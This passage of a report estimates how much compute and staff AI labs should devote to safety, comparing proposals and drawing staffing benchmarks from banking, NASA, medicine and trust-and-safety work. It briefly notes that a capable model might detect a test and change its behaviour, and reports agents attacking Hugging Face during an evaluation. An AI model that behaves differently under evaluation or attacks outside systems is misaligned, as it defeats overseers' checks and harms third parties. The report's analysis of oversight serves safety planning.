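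Lifland points out that an auditor has to check both that the lab used its known compute as it claimed and that it had no other compute. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a determined company could evade their basic method, but they argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a lab that reported using 20% for capabilities could be using 26%. A lab restricted to the 5% in the AI Futures Project's example could be using 11%, more than twice its limit.

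### The proposals on a common base

| Proposal or estimate | Safety's share | Of what | As a share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate for July 2026 | 6% | Research compute | 6% |
| Bengio and colleagues | At least 33% | Research budget | 33% if compute is divided like money |
| AI Futures Project, full minimums | 25% | All compute | 83% |
| Dean and Larsen, without pacing | 4% | All compute | 6% |
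| Dean and Larsen, with pacing | 11% | All compute | 37% |

The table counts all non-capabilities research in Dean and Larsen's examples as safety work, though some of it may not be about safety. OpenAI's 20% pledge doesn't fit in the table because it was a share of the compute the company had secured by July 2023.

The AI Futures Project's 25% is the most demanding figure in the table, even though it's lower than Bengio and colleagues' third. With pacing, Dean and Larsen's example also comes close to a third of research compute, but this is because capabilities research shrinks so much that a modest amount of other research makes up a large part of what is left.

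### Expert surveys

Surveys show broad support for safety work but don't establish how much of it labs should do. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what labs should do, and 51 replied. 98% of respondents at least somewhat agreed with each of five practices: risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits of models, safety restrictions on how people use them, and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

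Another statement was that a significant fraction of a lab's employees should work on safety and alignment rather than capabilities. Someone who considers 5% significant and someone who wants 40% could both agree with this. The experts who replied may also have been more concerned about safety than those who didn't.

In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed a much larger group of AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. About 70% thought society should give AI safety research more priority. This is useful evidence that safety's share should increase, but it doesn't give a target percentage. Both surveys also took place before AI agents began to do much of the labs' research.

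### Relabelling

A lab that has to meet a 25% safety target can do so by redefining safety. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring labs to publish that share of their research, so that auditors don't have to decide which research is about safety. A lab that used its published share for capabilities research would pay for all the work and give the results to its competitors.

Suppose a capabilities project costs $10 million and would earn a lab an extra $30 million because its rivals don't have the result. If the lab has to publish and rivals copy the method within weeks, the lab might earn only an extra $5 million. It would then lose $5 million on the project, so it would have a reason to use the chips for something else.

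Publication may discourage researchers from experimenting on the lab's newest systems, since the published code would reveal how those systems work. Their results might then not apply to the models that matter most. The group would allow some exceptions and let researchers ask auditors to approve more. Alternatively, it suggests that auditors keep the work private but estimate how much it would help the lab's own models.

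Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even when it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield likewise prefer to overcount capabilities work, and they ignore projects that use very little compute. Overcounting makes it harder to relabel capabilities work as safety work, but it also discourages useful safety research. If a lab has reached its cap on capabilities work, it has to take compute from its next model to run a large project that makes models both more honest and more capable.

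### Safety research that also raises capabilities

Some research really does advance both. A method for finding mistakes in a model's reasoning, for example, can help its developers fix them.

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared many language models' scores on safety tests with their general capability, and found that scores on several popular safety tests rose with capability. A lab could therefore improve its results on those tests by training a more capable model, without doing any safety research. This finding supports judging safety work by what it adds beyond general capability, though a project that improves both can still be worth doing.

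How much this overlap matters depends on what else the rule requires. The AI Futures Project assumes that using 25% of compute for safety would advance capabilities as much as using another 5% directly for capabilities, so a fifth of the safety compute effectively goes to capabilities. The table compares its proposal with a rule whose only requirement is 25% for safety, at a lab that gives 20% of its compute to customers.

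| Part of safety compute that effectively advances capabilities | Effective capabilities compute with both minimums | With the safety minimum alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 55% |
| One fifth | 10% | 60% |
| Half | 17.5% | 67.5% |
| All | 30% | 80% |

Even if all the safety research were really capabilities research, the minimum for customers would limit effective capabilities compute to 30%. The safety minimum alone would leave it at 55%, even with no overlap between safety and capabilities research. A minimum for customers also stops labs from moving the rest of their compute into capabilities research, as they do in Gan's model of a race.

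Some overlap between safety and capabilities work may be justified, because safety researchers need capable models to study. Before the large language models of the early 2020s, much of their work was theoretical or used small experiments. Slowing capabilities research too early could leave a well-funded safety team with less to study. But labs already have models whose behaviour they can't fully explain, so this argument is weaker than it was a few years ago.

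### Scarce talent

A lab can reallocate chips in a day, but training people to use them well may take years. If the invented lab raised safety's share of research compute from 5% to a third, its 210 safety researchers and evaluators would each have nearly seven times as much compute. They would probably use some of it on experiments of little value.

The shortage is a better argument for raising the share gradually than for leaving it low. Capabilities researchers already have many of the necessary skills, and some could move to safety work if the lab paid them to. The AI Futures Project would also let labs meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits, which often can't afford large experiments. OpenAI's Superalignment team complained that it had too little compute for the people it had.

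AI agents could also do more of the research, although people would still have to check it. Monitoring needs few extra staff. But if the rule counted monitoring as safety, a lab that monitored all its work at OpenAI's reported overhead would reach two thirds of a 25% target without doing any more research.

### Fixed shares and changing risk

The same percentage could be too high for a lab whose models are well behind the frontier and far too low for one whose models can design their own successors. The AI Futures Project makes a related criticism of its own proposal. A constant share provides most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak, but time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with safety research.

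The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes identifying which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and setting thresholds for them. A lab that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move resources from that research into serving customers, building applications, making automated research safer or helping society withstand the effects.

In the long term, the AI Futures Project would prefer to limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate each lab's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the lab would have to stay below a maximum such as 1% a month. A lab could meet the limit with better monitoring, a safer design or a pause, whichever worked best. The group concedes that 1% is enormously high. If three labs each ran that risk every month, the chance of catastrophe would reach 40% in about 17 months.

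A fixed share is easier to check than a risk limit, and it gives a government less room to punish a company it dislikes. One assessor might put a lab's monthly risk at 0.5% and another at 2%, with no record of past catastrophes to show which was closer.

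## Matching industry benchmarks to the functions of an AI lab

A lab could set a separate staffing target for each group of safety staff, based on the industry whose employees do the most similar job. Banks are a possible benchmark for compliance staff, who do roughly the same work at a lab, but not for researchers who study why a model gives deceptive answers, because banks employ no one to do that.

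### When a comparison holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the nuclear precedent and defends the practice. Critics say the two technologies are too different to compare, because nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy and its development is fast and hard to detect. Hatz argues that a precedent can supply concepts, warn against policies that failed and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, even if the two fields differ a lot. Copying a policy directly requires a much closer match. Borrowing a staffing ratio is direct copying, so the ratio should come from a job that closely resembles the one at the lab.

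Schuett similarly cautions that even good evidence about the three lines model from other industries might not carry over to AI companies, because they concentrate on research and a general-purpose technology creates broader risks than most products do. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists planned audits, redundant defences and safety buffers among the tools that labs could borrow, but warns that adapting them to AI can be difficult.

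*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts problems into three kinds: those that science hasn't settled, those where labs' practices conflict with established risk management, and those where companies haven't done what most experts agree on. A staffing benchmark helps most with the third kind, because people already know what the work is. Where the science is unsettled, a lab that hires up to an industry average may get people who don't yet know what to do.

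### Risk and compliance

Banks are a good benchmark for a lab's risk and compliance staff, because setting limits and challenging colleagues is much the same job in both places.

SaferAI has proposed a structure for labs that resembles the three lines model. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a chief risk officer runs the risk management process but individual senior managers own the risks.

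The framework also has a method for deciding how much protection a lab needs. The lab first sets a maximum acceptable risk, then pairs each threshold for a model's abilities with a threshold for the protections around it. In a fictional example, once a model scores 60% on a hacking benchmark, the lab must reach a certain level of security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. If the lab can't reach that level, it stops development until it can.

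In principle, a lab could set its staffing by working out how many people it needs to reach each threshold. Nobody can do that calculation yet. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods can't rigorously show that the protections keep the risk below the limit.

Industry benchmarks are cruder but available. The average US firm spends 1.34% of its wage bill on regulatory tasks under the narrow definition, which would be 67 of the invented lab's 5,000 people. Banks with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets spend about 3% of their running costs on compliance, which would be 150 people if headcount is proportional to spending. The larger community banks report spending at least 5.6% of their personnel costs on compliance, which would be at least 280 people. However, these banks are much smaller than the lab, and their figure probably includes time that loan officers spend on paperwork.

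The comparison is weakest on outside regulation. A lab has fewer rules to follow than a bank, so it needs fewer compliance staff, but it also has fewer outsiders to catch its mistakes. In aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours. Under the EU's code of practice, AI developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, though according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they have to fix their criteria in advance so they can't loosen them just before a release. A lab's risk staff therefore have to do some of the work that a regulator does elsewhere. Much of the harm would also fall on people outside the company, so the bank figures are probably too low for risk staff, even if they are too high for compliance staff.

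### Internal audit

Internal audit is the easiest function to benchmark, because auditors do similar work in most industries and there are recent headcounts. The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026) surveyed 373 heads of audit in late 2025. The averages below include outside staff who do internal audit work.

| Employees | All organisations | Financial services |
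|---|---|---|
| 5,000 or fewer | 7.7 auditors | 8.8 auditors |
| 5,001 to 10,000 | 17.0 auditors | 51.0 auditors |

The invented lab is at the top of the first row's size range, and firms with a few hundred employees pull that row's average down. Scaling down from the second row is probably fairer. If the typical organisation there has 7,500 employees, auditors make up 0.23% of staff overall and 0.68% in financial services, which would be 11 and 34 people at the lab. The survey covered only about 100 financial firms of all sizes, so the higher figure may come from just a few of them.

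These averages may be too low. In the same survey, 30% of heads of audit said they had too little funding. About a third also ran their organisation's risk management, which somebody else would have to audit.

Evidence on how much auditors achieve is limited. Schuett cites a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, which found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, though their perceptions may not match the actual change in risk.

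Schuett also considered how six conditions for good audits of ordinary IT systems would apply at a frontier developer. Auditors need an established method, for example, but none existed for frontier AI, and a new one could soon go out of date. Auditors also need enough time, which a company in a hurry to release a model may not give them. They need managers' support too, but AI developers have historically disliked formal processes.

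Frequent model releases also increase the number of auditors a lab needs. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, or 3.3 times a year. If a third of the lab's audit work concerns its models and the auditors repeat that part for every release, the total work is 1.8 times as large, and the range rises from 11–34 people to about 20–60.

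The lab wouldn't have to employ all its auditors. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists for particular audits. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its whole audit function in 2018, then combined outside and in-house auditors, and by 2024 did most of the work itself. A young AI company could do the same, though outsiders would need access to some of its most sensitive information.

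### Model evaluation

NASA's independent software verification, with its separate staff and budget, is a good model for how to organise a lab's evaluators.

Schuett gives several reasons why a lab's own evaluations might mislead it. The lab may never run the right test, or its test results may not predict what the model does in the real world. The people who train a model often evaluate it too, so they have a reason to play down bad results. A separate team would help with all of these. It would help less with the remaining problem, which is that most tests show what a model does without showing why. A capable AI model, unlike flight software, might detect a test and change its behaviour.

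The NASA staffing figures apply less well to an AI lab. Independent verification receives 0.16% of NASA's whole budget, and applying that share to the lab would give it only eight evaluators. Testing's share of a single project's cost is a more useful benchmark. Integration and testing took 6.3% to 11% of the Roman telescope's development cost, depending on the estimate, which is equivalent to 95 to 165 of the lab's 1,500 research staff.

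The telescope figure includes assembly, which inflates that range. However, the range is also too low for a lab that has to repeat its tests for every model, since NASA builds the telescope only once. The range also covers testing by the project's own team, so only some of the 95 to 165 would need to be independent.

### Evidence before release

Clinical testing is instead a benchmark for how much evidence a lab should have before it releases a model. The company developing a new drug bears the burden of proof, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that the drug is dangerous. For medical devices, US regulators combine the likelihood of a malfunction, the likelihood that it harms a patient and the number of patients exposed, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

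A lab could do similar arithmetic. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one of every million conversations, one in a thousand of those answers leads to harm, and the model has a billion conversations a week. On average, this would cause one harmful incident a week.

The comparison with medicine works for accidents but not for deliberate misuse. Attackers may try thousands of prompts until one gets past a model's safeguards, while patients don't try to make their pacemakers fail. The people at risk also differ. Patients in a trial have agreed to take part, and the first trials are small, but someone whose hospital loses its computers in an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model.

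Timing is a further problem. A clinical trial can take years, and a lab replaces its model several times in that period. Campos and colleagues also point out that an aircraft's safety risks begin when it flies, whereas an AI model can cause harm during development. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a check just before release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

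Labs could still adopt medicine's rule that the developer must provide the evidence, but they lack a trial that would provide it. Once a model is capable of serious harm, the lab has to show that it won't do that harm. As of early 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no method that could give strong guarantees of this for large language models. Medicine's standard of proof is therefore useful to labs, but its staffing numbers don't indicate how large a safety function should be.

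### Safeguards and security

Trust and safety departments at social networks do much the same work as a lab's safeguards staff, and in both cases much of the harm falls on people outside the company.

The work is harder at a lab in some ways. A moderator can often judge a post by reading it, but someone planning an attack might split the planning across dozens of harmless-looking requests to a model. Reviewers may need to know chemistry or computer security to recognise the pattern. Lists of possible misuses are also incomplete, and Ziosi and colleagues write that most organisations don't go through them systematically.

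A share of staff is a poor benchmark here, because the workload depends on how many people use the model rather than on the lab's headcount. Estimating the workload directly makes more sense. Suppose the lab's software passes between 10,000 and 40,000 cases a week to human reviewers. If each case takes ten minutes and each reviewer spends 30 hours a week on cases, one reviewer can handle 180 cases a week, and the lab would need 56 to 222 reviewers. Another 60 people to write rules, improve classifiers and investigate serious cases would bring the total to 116 to 282.

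These inputs are invented, but a real lab would know its own. If a better classifier halved the number of cases without missing more of the dangerous ones, the lab would need half as many reviewers and be just as safe.

The number of people needed for information security, as for guarding a nuclear site, depends even less on company size. A lab of 2,000 people has much the same model weights to protect as a lab of 10,000, and the right number of security staff depends mainly on who might try to steal them. Schuett cites a report by the research organisation RAND suggesting that frontier developers couldn't defend themselves against the most advanced attackers, so a lab that copied another's staffing might be just as vulnerable. The number of guards at a nuclear site is no guide either, because guards and security engineers do such different jobs. The calculation below therefore leaves the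 invented lab's security team at 120.

### Safety research

Safety research has the weakest parallel in other industries. Radiation protection staff at a nuclear plant apply methods established decades ago, so their employer can estimate how many people the job takes. Safety researchers at an AI lab are still looking for methods, which makes their work closer to research on a disease that has no treatment. Nobody sets the size of that research effort as a percentage of hospital staff.

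Even recognising a problem can require research. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) compares AI developers with the organisations behind *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, where people gradually accepted warning signs as normal. It acknowledges that AI failures are more diffuse and harder to measure, and that it is often unclear whether strange behaviour is a warning at all. Shuttle engineers could inspect the seals for damage after each flight, but researchers at an AI lab may first have to invent an equivalent inspection.

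This is a reason for a lab to spend a larger share on safety research than an industry with mature methods does, but it doesn't show how much larger. The calculation therefore uses a range. The lower figure is the lab's current 150 safety researchers. The upper figure is 500, a third of its research staff, which applies the proposal by Bengio and colleagues to people instead of budgets.

### The benchmarks applied to the invented lab

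| Function | Calculation | Range | Lab's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and compliance | 1.34% to 3% of 5,000 | 67–150 | 40 |
| Internal audit | 0.23% to 0.68% of 5,000 | 11–34 | 10 |
| Evaluators | 6.3% to 11% of 1,500 | 95–165 | 60 |
| Safeguards | 56 to 222 reviewers, plus 60 others | 116–282 | 200 |
| Information security | No benchmark | 120 | 120 |
| Total without safety research | | 409–751 | 430 |
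| Safety researchers | No benchmark; 10% to a third of 1,500 | 150–500 | 150 |
| Whole safety function | | 559–1,251 | 580 |

The range for the whole safety function is 11% to 25% of staff. The lab, at 11.6%, is just inside it. The range is wide mostly because there is no industry figure for safety research.

The lab's total looks acceptable only because it has plenty of safeguards staff. The three groups that check other people's work are all below the lower figures: risk and compliance by 27 people, evaluators by 35 and internal audit by one. Reaching the lower figures in all three would take 63 more people, or 1.3% of current staff, and reaching the higher ones would take 239, or 4.8%. A regulator who set a minimum of 11% for the whole safety function wouldn't notice the shortage.

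### How the base changes the answer

Applying the same percentages to a different group of staff can reverse these results.

| Function | Range if the base is all staff | Range if the base is research staff | Lab's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and compliance | 67–150 | 20–45 | 40 |
| Internal audit | 11–34 | 3–10 | 10 |
| Evaluators | 315–550 | 95–165 | 60 |

If every benchmark is applied to research staff, the lab already has enough risk staff and auditors. If every benchmark is applied to all staff, the lab needs at least five times as many evaluators as it has. It is best to size each function against whatever creates its work. A lab that hires 1,000 salespeople will have more contracts to check and more customer data to protect, so its compliance team should grow, but it won't need more evaluators because it will have no more models to test.

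If testing took 6.3% to 11% of research compute, it alone would use more than the 5% the lab now uses for all safety work. That is probably too much, because testing, like most safety work, needs relatively little compute. Compute is a much better base for monitoring AI agents, because the monitoring needed grows with the agents' work.

### Growth and automation

Most of the benchmarks come from organisations that change slowly, but a fast-growing lab that hires for its present size will always be behind. Suppose the lab doubles its staff every year and needs six months to hire and train a risk manager. By the time the new people are ready, the lab has about 7,070 employees, and the range for risk and compliance has risen from 67–150 people to 95–212.

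AI agents cause a bigger problem. At Anthropic, Claude already leads about a quarter of AI research and development. If agents did a quarter of the invented lab's research, its 1,500 research staff would produce as much as 2,000 people would without agents, and the range for evaluators would rise to 126–220. If agents also did a quarter of the evaluation work, the range would return to 95–165.

A ratio of evaluators to researchers therefore remains a useful benchmark only if both kinds of work become automated at the same speed. Suppose agents do 90% of the research but only half of the evaluation. The 1,500 research staff now produce as much as 15,000 people did before. Evaluating that output takes the work of 945 to 1,650 people, so with agents doing half of that work, the lab still needs about 470 to 825 human evaluators. A lab that kept to the old range of 95 to 165 would appear to meet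 the benchmark while leaving most of the research unchecked.

Lab-wide headcounts would then be less useful than measures of the checking itself, such as what share of agents' work independent reviewers check, how often they find a serious problem that the agents' own checks missed, and how long people take to read urgent alerts.
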